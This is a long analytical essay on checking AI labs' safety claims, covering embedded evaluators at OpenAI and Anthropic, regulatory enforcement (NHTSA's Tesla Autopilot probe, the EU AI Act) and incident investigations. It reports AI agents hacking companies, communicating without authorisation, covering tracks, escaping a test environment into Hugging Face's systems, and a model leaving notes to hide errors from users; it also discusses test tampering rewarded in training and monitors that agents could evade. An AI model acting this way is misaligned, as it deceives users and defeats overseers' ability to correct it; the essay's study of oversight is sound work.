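According to its *Featured Research*, METR accepts no payment for its work on companies' models, although Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens (units of model use). In the six months to August 2026, it raised about $71 million in commitments from other sources to fund its research. A company annoyed with METR therefore has no fee to withhold, but it could still withdraw access, which Brundage and colleagues identified as a second threat to an evaluator's independence.

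According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. Goodfire may well help OpenAI build safer models, but work done mainly for OpenAI's researchers gives the public little independent evidence about those models.

### Who decides what the public sees

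Redactions can be necessary, but they are less harmful if readers know about them. A reader who knows that a company removed the evidence for a conclusion can treat that conclusion with caution. If the evaluator can't mention the removal, the reader may assume that nothing important is missing.

Earlier arrangements gave evaluators less freedom to speak. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. In a pilot from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI's staff accompanied the researchers, who used company devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI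 had redacted, and they hadn't verified the fixes OpenAI said it had made.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) handled redactions better. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in this pilot study of the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing that mattered to METR's conclusions, so readers who couldn't see the redacted material at least had METR's opinion of how much it mattered.

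Apollo's agreement with OpenAI allows a similar explanation. OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, but it can remove confidential evidence that supports a finding. The public might then read that training rewarded deception but see no examples of it.

The rule about conversations is stricter. Apollo can't publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor failed for two weeks. Apollo could look for the gap in the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm the failure. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could publish that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limited the conclusions, but it couldn't publish what the engineer had said. The rule protects OpenAI from mistaken gossip, but it can also hide problems that nobody wrote down.

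### Apollo's four claims

Apollo will assess four claims about OpenAI's models. It will publish one report on training incentives and another on evaluations, internal use and whether people could detect subversion (covert action against the developers' intentions).

**"Training did not incentivize subversion."** Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever scores well, including behaviour that no engineer intended. Suppose a model attempts a programming task eight times. The six honest attempts score 0.5 on average, and the two that tamper with the test score 1. Training on these results would push the model towards tampering. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo will see training attempts, their rewards and any available reasoning, so it can look for tasks where subversion was rewarded.

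Finding many such tasks would disprove the claim, but showing that there were none would be harder. If Apollo read 3,000 randomly chosen attempts and found no rewarded subversion, a run of 10 million attempts could still contain up to about 10,000 cases, by the same arithmetic as for refusal tests that find no failures. Software could search every attempt, but only for patterns it could recognise.

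An obvious place for Apollo to start is OpenAI's disclosure that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. Apollo could check whether training attempts containing these notes scored better than others, and try to trace the cause. A single faulty dataset would be much easier to fix than a weak pressure spread over hundreds of kinds of task, and Apollo worries that companies therefore have a reason to prefer the first explanation.

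**"Strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit subversion."** One clear case of subversion would disprove this claim. Finding none would support it only to the extent that the tests were demanding and the model didn't recognise them as tests. Embedded access helps because Apollo can also test earlier checkpoints, which may be worse at recognising tests.

In its list of past assessments on *Scheming research*, Apollo Research reports finding no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol poses a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it used for comparison. This comparison is useful for spotting a sudden change, but a model can be no worse than its predecessors and still subvert its developers' intentions.

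**"Models have not attempted subversion during internal use."** One confirmed attempt would disprove this claim. KJZZ reports that during the summer OpenAI's agents hacked into companies, communicated without authorisation and attempted to cover their tracks. The claim therefore seems true, if at all, only for particular models and dates, or under a definition of subversion that excludes those episodes. Apollo's access covers only agreed models and periods, so a favourable finding would apply only to those.

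Apollo will see the behaviour that OpenAI's monitors have flagged. It would also need to read a random sample of unflagged sessions to learn what the monitors missed.

**"Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable."** Evaluators could test this claim by instructing a model to work against its developers, mixing those sessions with ordinary ones, and measuring how many the monitors catch and how many false alarms they raise. Testers check human overseers in a similar way, by planting errors for them to find. A low catch rate would refute the claim, while a high one would give it only some support, because a model that subverts on instruction may be easier to catch than one that does so for its own reasons. Evaluators could also check intervention records. If these show that a model was repeatedly trained on acceptable-looking reasoning, its reasoning may have become less informative.

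To show that its models behaved well in internal use, OpenAI must also show that its monitors would have caught misbehavior. If a model makes five independent attempts to misbehave, the chance that the monitors miss them all is about 59% if they catch 10% of attempts, but only 0.001% if they catch 90%. Even the second figure is too low if the model has found one reliable way around the monitor and uses it every time. According to METR's *Updates*, outside testers found weaknesses in the internal monitoring of both Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026. Apollo's finding on detectability therefore deserves more attention than a record of internal use with no detected misbehavior.

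### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR also reviews reports in which Anthropic assesses the risks of its own models. It began doing so nearly a year before Anthropic announced the embedded programme, and it lists five such reviews.

| Date of review | What METR reviewed |
|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk, from summer 2025 |
| 12 March 2026 | The report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 |
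| 8 May 2026 | The section on automated research and development in the February 2026 risk report |
| 20 October 2026 | The section on misalignment in high-stakes settings in the August 2026 risk report |
| 5 November 2026 | The section on automated research and development in the August 2026 risk report |

For the pilot, METR (2025) received the unredacted report and a draft of an internal review by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team. Anthropic also answered written questions and let METR interview key employees. METR tried to indicate which of its conclusions depended on nonpublic evidence.

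In its May review, METR (2026) also used evidence from its review two months earlier. That evidence included five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public report, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

An outsider with this material can check whether Anthropic's conclusions follow from its evidence, whether the redacted passages affect those conclusions, and whether the company's own critics raised objections that the report ignored. These checks are useful because a risk report can reach unsupported conclusions even when every fact in it is correct. But the company still decides which risks to write about and supplies most of the facts. A reviewer who asks how many times a monitor failed needs the logs to verify the company's answer.

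Embedding could close part of this gap. METR can now look for problems that Anthropic didn't mention, instead of testing Anthropic's argument. METR still couldn't count on catching a company determined to deceive it, since staff could keep a damaging document out of the systems METR can search.

### Objections to the programmes

The most common complaint about OpenAI's programme is that it gives assessors less than the "employee-like access" Altman promised in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx of the AI safety group Nightingale says that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. thezvi adds that none of the assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

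OpenAI acknowledges that METR's task is "less expansive" than METR had proposed. METR wanted to broadly survey misaligned behaviour and analyse internal incidents. OpenAI has preliminarily agreed to a second METR assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring, but the two organisations have not settled its scope.

OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on assurance, says assessors will get "deep access" to the tools and models most important for checking key safety claims. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* also quotes the company as saying that this is only the first phase.

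Starting with a pilot is reasonable, and a narrow question can produce a firmer answer than a broad one. But a lack of standards doesn't explain why OpenAI is giving METR access to one training run when Anthropic had agreed to much wider access a month earlier. Anthropic's terms are also untested, and METR's first report will be a better guide to them than Anthropic's announcement.

If an employee who isn't on OpenAI's list of approved interviewees approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. That helps an assessor who already knows whom to ask for, but does little for an employee who wants to report a problem without the company finding out. METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff.

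The teams are also small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", says Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. AI agents can help with the reading, but the investigators of the Hugging Face attack relied heavily on agents and rated the agents' judgement significantly worse than human researchers'. Still, two people found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring within three weeks. A small team can show that a safeguard has a fault much more easily than it can show that the whole company is safe.

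Finally, the companies choose their own evaluators, as the factories in Gujarat did when so many audits were false. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objects that OpenAI also approves individual team members in many cases. Apollo has a long relationship with OpenAI, and 12 of the 16 assessments Apollo lists are of OpenAI models. Some of those assessments were unflattering, including one that found GPT-5 behaved deceptively in some scenarios. That is some evidence of independence, but a company can still decline to invite a harsh evaluator back.

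### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators need employees to speak frankly to them. On 8 October 2026, three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, published a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership about their dismissal the week before. They worried that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly, and they urged the company to keep its promise to work with outside evaluators.

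Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says managers told him he was fired for the way he communicated with METR, without giving details or putting anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes OpenAI really fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

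Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing the company's intellectual property. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the letter says he took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

OpenAI's research leaders give a different account in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They say a thorough investigation found that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that it also found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They deny that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and say the company forgives mistakes made in good faith. OpenAI said it remained committed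 to embedding outside assessors, and announced its four agreements the following month.

OpenAI hasn't said publicly which information the researchers mishandled, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Under either account, evaluators could learn less, because an employee who doesn't know what got three colleagues fired may decide it is safest to tell an assessor as little as possible. OpenAI could reduce this risk by publishing clear rules on what staff may tell assessors, without discussing the individual cases.

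### The White House Accord and the first reports

OpenAI links its programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed in September 2026. OpenAI says the signatories agreed to independent assessments of their safety controls. The Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026) describes the agreement as voluntary and says it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. OpenAI could plausibly meet such a commitment with its four agreements and still fall short of what Altman promised, because independent assessment doesn't require employee-like access.

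By late November, METR's list of publications included no report from either embedded programme. METR published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report after the October agreement, but labelled both as external. Apollo hasn't said when its four months at OpenAI will begin. METR has promised that its report on Anthropic will describe the scope, access and other limits of its work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

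## What can a regulator establish and enforce?

Embedded evaluators see what a company has agreed to show them, and the company decides whether to act on their findings. A regulator doesn't need the company's consent to demand evidence under threat of a fine, make the company fix a fault, and check later whether the fix worked. The American regulator did all three when it investigated Tesla's Autopilot. That case concerned a human oversight mechanism, because the regulator mainly asked whether Tesla's design kept drivers watching the road.

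### What investigators found about Autopilot

Autopilot combines cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The driver must supervise it constantly and take over when necessary. The car warns drivers who seem inattentive and can switch Autopilot off if they ignore the warnings.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, began investigating Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021. The investigation started with 11 crashes at emergency scenes marked by warning lights, flares or cones, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*. In June 2022 NHTSA moved to an engineering analysis, which it must do before it can demand a recall. Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. agency upgrades Tesla Autopilot safety probe, step before possible recall* reports that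 most drivers in the crashes under review seemed to have complied with Tesla's alerts.

In its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, NHTSA required Tesla and competitors that sell similar systems to provide information, tested cars itself, and held technical meetings with Tesla about particular crashes. An auditor working for Tesla could not have made Tesla's competitors hand over their engineering data. *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially alleged to be in use. Investigators studied video, data recorders and logs in depth for 446 of these crashes, but relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts for the other 510, with video and logs for only some.

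| Outcome of the review | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path | 211 |
| The car left the road where grip was poor, such as on a wet surface | 145 |
| The driver switched off Autosteer by accident and the car left the road | 111 |
| Set aside: too little data, another vehicle at fault, Autopilot not in use, or otherwise unrelated | 489 |

The 211 frontal crashes killed 14 people. In 109 of them, investigators could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 crashes and for at least ten seconds in 19. At 110 km/h, a car covers about 150 metres in five seconds. In 82% of the 135 crashes where investigators worked out how the driver responded, the driver didn't brake or braked less than a second before impact.

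The design could also make it dangerous to intervene. When a driver turned the wheel hard enough to override Autosteer, the steering assistance stopped but the cruise control stayed on. Some drivers apparently didn't realise they were now steering. Of the 55 crashes after an override that NHTSA studied in depth, 43 happened less than five seconds later. Competing systems that NHTSA tested let the driver adjust the steering, then resumed lane-keeping automatically. NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" because it combined weak checks on driver attention with a system that did a lot of the driving. It also thought the name "Autopilot" encouraged drivers to trust the system too much.

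These figures don't measure how often drivers catch Autopilot's mistakes. A driver who brakes in time usually leaves no crash to investigate, so NHTSA saw few of the mistakes that drivers caught, though it saw many of those they missed. It also couldn't calculate a reliable crash rate, because Tesla largely receives automatic data only about crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and only 18% of crashes reported to police set off airbags. The investigation therefore didn't establish whether driving with Autopilot is more or less dangerous than driving without it.

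NHTSA's investigation gave good evidence that drivers could satisfy Tesla's checks without paying enough attention. The tests and the comparison with competitors support the agency's view that Autopilot's design contributed to crashes, although inattentive people crash ordinary cars too. In *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the closing summary of the investigation, NHTSA concluded that the design had led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes".

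### The recall

After meetings with NHTSA, Tesla filed a recall of 2,031,220 cars on 12 December 2023. Tesla said in the filing that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". According to Digital Trends, Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but carried out the recall voluntarily. However, NHTSA was already at the stage from which it could seek a recall, so "voluntarily" needs some qualification.

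Tesla sent the remedy to the cars as a software update. NHTSA lists the remedy's five parts and questions each one in a letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024).

| Problem | Tesla's change | NHTSA's follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers don't know which functions are on | An optional setting that makes an accidental override switch off the cruise control too | The setting is off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers can change it while driving |
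| Autopilot works on roads other than highways | Stricter attention checks near traffic controls | Demanded weekly counts of the resulting warnings |
| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as they switch it on | More monitoring just after activation | Would investigate why Tesla later changed the sensitivity of this check |
| Drivers stop paying attention later | A one-week suspension after repeated forced shutdowns | Demanded weekly counts of warnings and suspensions |
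| Alerts are hard to notice | Larger text, higher on the screen, in two models | Asked whether Tesla had tested the change with people |

An inspector with a checklist could have confirmed that Tesla had made every change. But the optional setting can only help drivers who turn it on, so the inspector would have learned little about its effect by confirming that two million cars had it.

### Did the remedy work?

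NHTSA closed its investigation on 25 April 2024 and opened another the same day to find out whether the remedy was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes in cars that already had the update, none with reported injuries. Nine were frontal crashes, six involved poor grip and five followed an accidental override. The agency's laboratory also tested cars with the cabin camera covered and found that the update made no discernible difference to when the warnings began.

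The 20 crashes show that the remedy didn't prevent every crash of the kinds it was meant to address. Telling whether it made such crashes rarer would require knowing how far people drove with Autopilot on. Even with exact mileage, the estimate would be imprecise, because 20 crashes are compatible with a long-run average of anywhere from about 12 to 31 over the same distance. A remedy that cut crashes by a third could therefore be hard to distinguish from one that did nothing.

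NHTSA demanded Tesla's weekly mileage with Autopilot on and off, and with and without the recall remedy. It asked for details of every crash, including the time between the last warning and the impact. It also asked whether Tesla had predicted how many crashes each change would prevent, and requested internal messages about the recall. A regulator can use this information to test whether a remedy works, rather than whether the company complied. Under the law in force at the time, refusing to answer could cost Tesla up to $27,168 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $136 million for a related series of violations.

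Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, saw the letter as proof that the recall had done little. He told Transport Topics (*NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix*) that Tesla had tried "the least possible remedy" to see what it could get away with. NHTSA expressed serious doubts about the remedy in the letter, but wrote it to gather evidence before reaching a conclusion.

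NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) records that Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the cars, or 98.8%, by January 2026. This is an excellent result for a recall, but it only measures how many cars received the update. A Digital Trends timeline that runs to October 2026 lists no outcome for the inquiry into whether the remedy worked.

NHTSA has also opened investigations into Full Self-Driving (FSD), a more capable Tesla system that still requires constant supervision. Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026) reports that one of these investigations became an engineering analysis in March. NHTSA suspects that the system fails to detect when glare or dust obscures its cameras' view, or warns the driver too late. A driver warned immediately before a crash can't be expected to take over in time. Tesla's own analysis found that a later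 update might have affected three of the nine crashes, and NHTSA plans to examine how well that update works.

Crashes have continued. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla hit a parked patrol car in California, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he was asleep with FSD on, though investigators hadn't confirmed that it was active. The following month, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described further cases from federal records, but redactions limited what the public could learn. These reports don't show whether the 2023 remedy reduced crashes.

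### Human factors validation of medical devices

NHTSA asked Tesla about tests with human participants after two million cars were on the road. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks makers of many medical devices for such tests before sale. Its 2016 guidance, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices*, describes how to run them. The guidance isn't binding, but a manufacturer that doesn't follow it needs another way to show that people can use the device safely.

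Suppose a company makes an infusion pump that uses AI to recommend doses, and nurses must reject any dose that looks wrong. The company first identifies the critical tasks, which are those that could cause serious harm if done wrongly or not at all. Rejecting a dose calculated from the wrong body weight would be one. The company then recruits at least 15 representative users from each distinct group. If both hospital nurses and patients at home will use the pump, the company must test both groups and can't substitute its own engineers for either.

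The participants use the final design in realistic conditions, without coaching, after the same training real users would get. Observers record each error, near miss and difficulty, then ask the participants what happened. If a nurse accepts the wrong dose, the company has to find out why. Perhaps the screen hid the patient's weight, or an alarm distracted her. The company then changes the design and tests it again, or explains why the remaining risk is acceptable.

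A design document could establish that the pump displays the patient's weight and has a button for rejecting a dose, but not that a busy nurse would look at the weight and press the button. Warning labels and training manuals have the same weakness.

A sample of 15 is good at revealing common problems. If 20% of users would make a particular error, the chance of seeing it at least once is:

1 − 0.8^15 ≈ 0.96

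A test with 15 users has a 54% chance of revealing an error that 5% of users would make. It also gives a poor estimate of how common an error is. If 3 of 15 nurses accept the wrong dose, the true rate could plausibly be from about 4% to 48%. The FDA's guidance therefore concentrates on the causes and consequences of errors rather than a pass mark.

A short test can also miss automation bias that develops slowly. A nurse new to the pump may check every dose, then check fewer after a year without a mistake. Tesla could have run a similar test on new drivers and found that they watched the road carefully. Testing before sale can remove bad designs, but a regulator still needs evidence from ordinary use.

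### Who enforces the EU AI Act

National market surveillance authorities enforce the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as hiring and credit tools. The European Commission, through its AI Office, enforces the rules for providers of general-purpose models.

| | High-risk systems | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcer | National market surveillance authorities | European Commission |
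| Evidence it can demand | Documentation, training and test data, and source code if other evidence isn't enough | Documents and information, plus access to the model for its own evaluation |
| Orders it can make | Correct, withdraw or recall the system | Comply with the Act, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| Usual maximum fine for breaking these duties | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | The same |
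| When it can enforce them | From 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit; from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Since 2 August 2026 |

The first duties for high-risk systems under the EU AI Act were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them just before then (Bauer, 2026, *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*). National authorities therefore can't yet penalise a bank when its loan officers fail to oversee a credit-scoring system as Article 26 requires.

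When those duties apply, a national authority will be able to check more than the provider's own Article 43 assessment. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, can also request documentation and, if it isn't enough, ask for a technical test of the system.

Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, doubts that a regulator can verify whether oversight is effective. He argues that the ability to override a system is invisible from outside, and that a regulator can observe only procedures, such as who received training. But he also cites a randomised study in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee ligament injuries from scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. If researchers can measure automation bias in clinicians, a regulator with access to a workplace could in principle measure it too.

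According to Bauer, under the Commission's draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, adding a person doesn't exempt a system if that person can't overturn its output. So an employer couldn't avoid the high-risk rules by having a manager sign off on whatever a hiring tool recommends.

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models apply more directly to refusal mechanisms. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks and test their models by trying to make them misbehave. If the documents a provider supplies aren't enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It could try to get past a chatbot's safeguards, order the provider to strengthen them, and test them again.

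The Act has little enforcement record so far. The duties for high-risk systems haven't taken effect, and the Commission has had its enforcement powers over model providers for only four months. Its bans on certain practices, such as some kinds of social scoring, have applied since February 2025, but they don't depend on how well a person supervises the system.

### New York and the Federal Trade Commission

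New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). Large developers of frontier models must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, follow what they publish, and report serious incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

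The bill that New York's legislature originally passed would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law doesn't include that ban. The law therefore lets officials punish a company that misdescribes its safeguards or breaks its own published rules, but not one that honestly describes weak safeguards. The penalties are also small next to the revenue of any company large enough to be covered.

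The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, can already act against companies that deceive their customers. If a company advertised that its chatbot reliably refuses to discuss suicide methods with children, the FTC could demand the company's test results and compare them with the claim. It often settles such cases with orders that bind a company for years and require outside assessments, so it can also check the company's conduct after the settlement.

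On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide inquiry that includes Anthropic and OpenAI, as Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*. Axios described it as an inquiry into AI safety. The inquiry is not a finding that either company broke the law. Under its usual powers, the FTC can readily challenge a false promise about a safeguard. If a company makes no promise, deception is harder to allege, and the FTC would have to show something else, such as that the product caused substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid.

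### Government institutes that test but can't give orders

AISI, part of Britain's technology ministry, and CAISI, part of the US Department of Commerce, are institutes that test frontier models by agreement with the companies. They are not regulators and have no legal power to demand a model, delay its release or fine anyone.

A company may act on findings from AISI and CAISI without being compelled to, as OpenAI did when it fixed the faults they reported in 2025. But AISI couldn't verify the final fix for a jailbreak it found in GPT-5.5. A regulator with the Commission's powers could have demanded access to the corrected version.

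The lack of legal powers may also help the institutes. A company's engineers can show AISI an unfinished safeguard without creating evidence for a prosecution, and may speak more freely than they would to an agency that could fine their employer. An institute that became a regulator could lose some of this early access. Keeping the two roles separate might be better. The institute would do the tests, and a regulator could order a test or act on the results. This would only work if the company knew in advance which findings the institute would pass on.

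### What limits a regulator

Regulators often have fewer specialists than the companies they oversee. Automotive Fleet's *DOT Audit Criticizes Federal Safety Investigations* (2015) reports that government auditors examined NHTSA after it missed a faulty ignition switch in General Motors cars, and found the agency hampered by problems with staffing, training and data analysis. According to The Regulatory Review's *Reforming Automobile Defects Investigations* (2015), NHTSA had information in 2007 that linked the switch to fatal accidents, but the recall came only in 2014. An ignition switch is a fairly simple part compared with a frontier model, and an agency that examines frontier models needs people who could earn far more at an AI company.

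Legal power to demand data doesn't help if the company never collected it. In the FSD investigation, Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently. NHTSA concluded, in a report quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, that Tesla might have under-reported crashes as a result. Rules about what companies must record, and for how long, therefore matter as much as the power to inspect the records. Mandatory crash reports partly remedy this, and they supplied the 510 crashes in NHTSA's second review of Autopilot.

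A regulator can also come to favour the industry it oversees, which political scientists call regulatory capture. It may rely on companies for technical advice, and its staff may come from those companies or hope to work for them later. Manufacturers' fees pay for part of the FDA's work on medical devices. The Tesla case isn't clear evidence of capture, because NHTSA publicly criticised Tesla's design and reopened the question of the remedy on the day it closed the first investigation. But outsiders often can't tell whether an agency is slow because it favours a company or because it has too few engineers. They could judge this more easily if the agency published its evidence.

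NHTSA's delays are better documented. Insurance Journal (2023) reports that 26 of 27 NHTSA investigations in a government sample missed the agency's own deadlines. Tesla's Autopilot recall came 28 months after the investigation began. By October 2026, 34 months after the recall, NHTSA had not published an answer on whether it worked. Tesla changed the software repeatedly in that time, so even a firm answer might describe a version that few drivers still use.

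Slow investigations can also be unfair to companies. In 2022, NHTSA opened an inquiry into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas. It closed the case in July 2026 because it had found little danger to drivers, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). Tesla spent four years under suspicion over a problem that did not justify a recall.

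If the law allows it, an agency can reduce the harm from delay by ordering temporary measures while it investigates. For example, switching off a driving feature on some roads for six months may be easier to justify than a permanent ban. But the agency has to act on incomplete evidence, so it will sometimes restrict a safeguard or product that was working well.

### When a regulator is needed

A regulator is most useful when a failure could seriously harm people who never agreed to the risk. The officers in the patrol car had no contract with Tesla and no way to check how it monitored its drivers. Other road users can't avoid a car the way a customer can, by refusing to buy it after a bad audit.

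The case is stronger still if the operator holds the evidence and has reason to conceal it, or if fixing the fault would put it at a competitive disadvantage. A carmaker whose system repeatedly warns inattentive drivers may lose customers to one whose system doesn't. A regulator can impose the same requirement on both.

Besides legal powers, a regulator needs a standard that a bad safeguard would fail, enough experts to run the tests, and records that the company can't choose to stop keeping. When it orders a remedy, it should also decide what evidence would show that the remedy had worked and when it will check. For Autopilot, the regulator could have required Tesla to test the changes on drivers before releasing them, and to report crashes and mileage from the first day.

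## What does an investigation after an incident reveal?

An incident reviewer usually studies a single failure and works out how it got past each safeguard that should have stopped it, though NHTSA looked for patterns across hundreds of Autopilot crashes. Studying one failure can expose weaknesses nobody had thought to test, such as managers who never watched the people they were supposed to supervise, but it gives little idea of how often the safeguards fail.

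### How an investigation works

Suppose an AI system wrongly recommends stopping a disabled man's benefits, a caseworker approves the recommendation, and the man loses his home. An investigator would normally take six steps:

1. Preserve the evidence, including the logs, the software version and a copy of what the caseworker saw, before anyone changes or deletes it.
2. Build a timeline from several sources, such as the system's logs, the caseworker's memory and the man's phone calls to the agency.
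3. List the safeguards that should have acted. Here they might be the caseworker's review, an automatic check for vulnerable claimants and the complaints line.
4. Explain why each one didn't.
5. Recommend changes, and address each one to somebody with the power to make it.
6. Track the recommendations until there is evidence that the changes work.

A weak investigation often stops at the fourth step and concludes that the caseworker made a mistake. That may be true, but it leaves the next caseworker working under the same conditions. If the caseworker had 40 seconds for each file, the investigator should find out who set that limit and whether anyone had warned that person about it.

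Finding causes is different from assigning blame, which means deciding who broke a rule and what should happen to them. People who fear punishment tend to say less, so some industries separate the two. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents, and federal law bars people from using its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. But a report that attributes an accident to many causes can make a negligent manager's decision look like just one of them, and someone else then has to decide who was responsible.

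### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a safety driver behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The NTSB published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as other things, including a bicycle. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded her earlier movements, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path. The software's designers hadn't allowed for pedestrians outside a crosswalk. The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact but held off braking for a second, a delay Uber had added to prevent false alarms.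 The driver had been looking down at her phone until about a second before the crash.

| Safeguard | Why it didn't prevent the crash |
|---|---|
| Uber's software | It never predicted Herzberg's path, and it delayed braking |
| Volvo's automatic emergency braking | Uber switched it off whenever its own software was driving |
| The safety driver | She was looking at her phone |
| A second person in the car | Uber had stopped using one a few months earlier |
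| Uber's managers | They could review video of drivers but rarely did |
| The state of Arizona | It had no process for checking the safety of companies' test plans |

The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which develops when people supervise a machine but rarely have to intervene. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and ineffective supervision of drivers as contributing factors, along with Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did.

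The NTSB's six recommendations covered much more than the driver's conduct. It asked NHTSA to make companies submit safety assessments before testing on public roads, which was voluntary at the time, and asked Arizona to require a plan for managing inattentive drivers. The NTSB can't enforce its recommendations, but it publicly tracks each one and whether it finds the response acceptable.

The criminal case was narrower. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber in 2019. They charged the driver the following year, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. If the prosecution had been the only inquiry, the public might have learned little about the missing second person or the unwatched video.

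The NTSB's most useful findings for anyone checking human oversight concern Uber's supervision of its drivers. Uber had a person in the car who could stop it, and cameras that would have shown whether she was paying attention. Before anyone died, a manager could have discovered how often drivers looked at their phones by watching a random sample of the recordings.

### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block hacking to see what the models could do. Safety therefore depended on keeping the agents in a closed environment, noticing if they got out, and stopping them.

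The technical report that OpenAI published in August shows that its staff had several chances to do so.

| Date | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left each other messages through an internal software service during training; some reached the internet | A team noticed both around 26 May |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator control of the service during a hacking test | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
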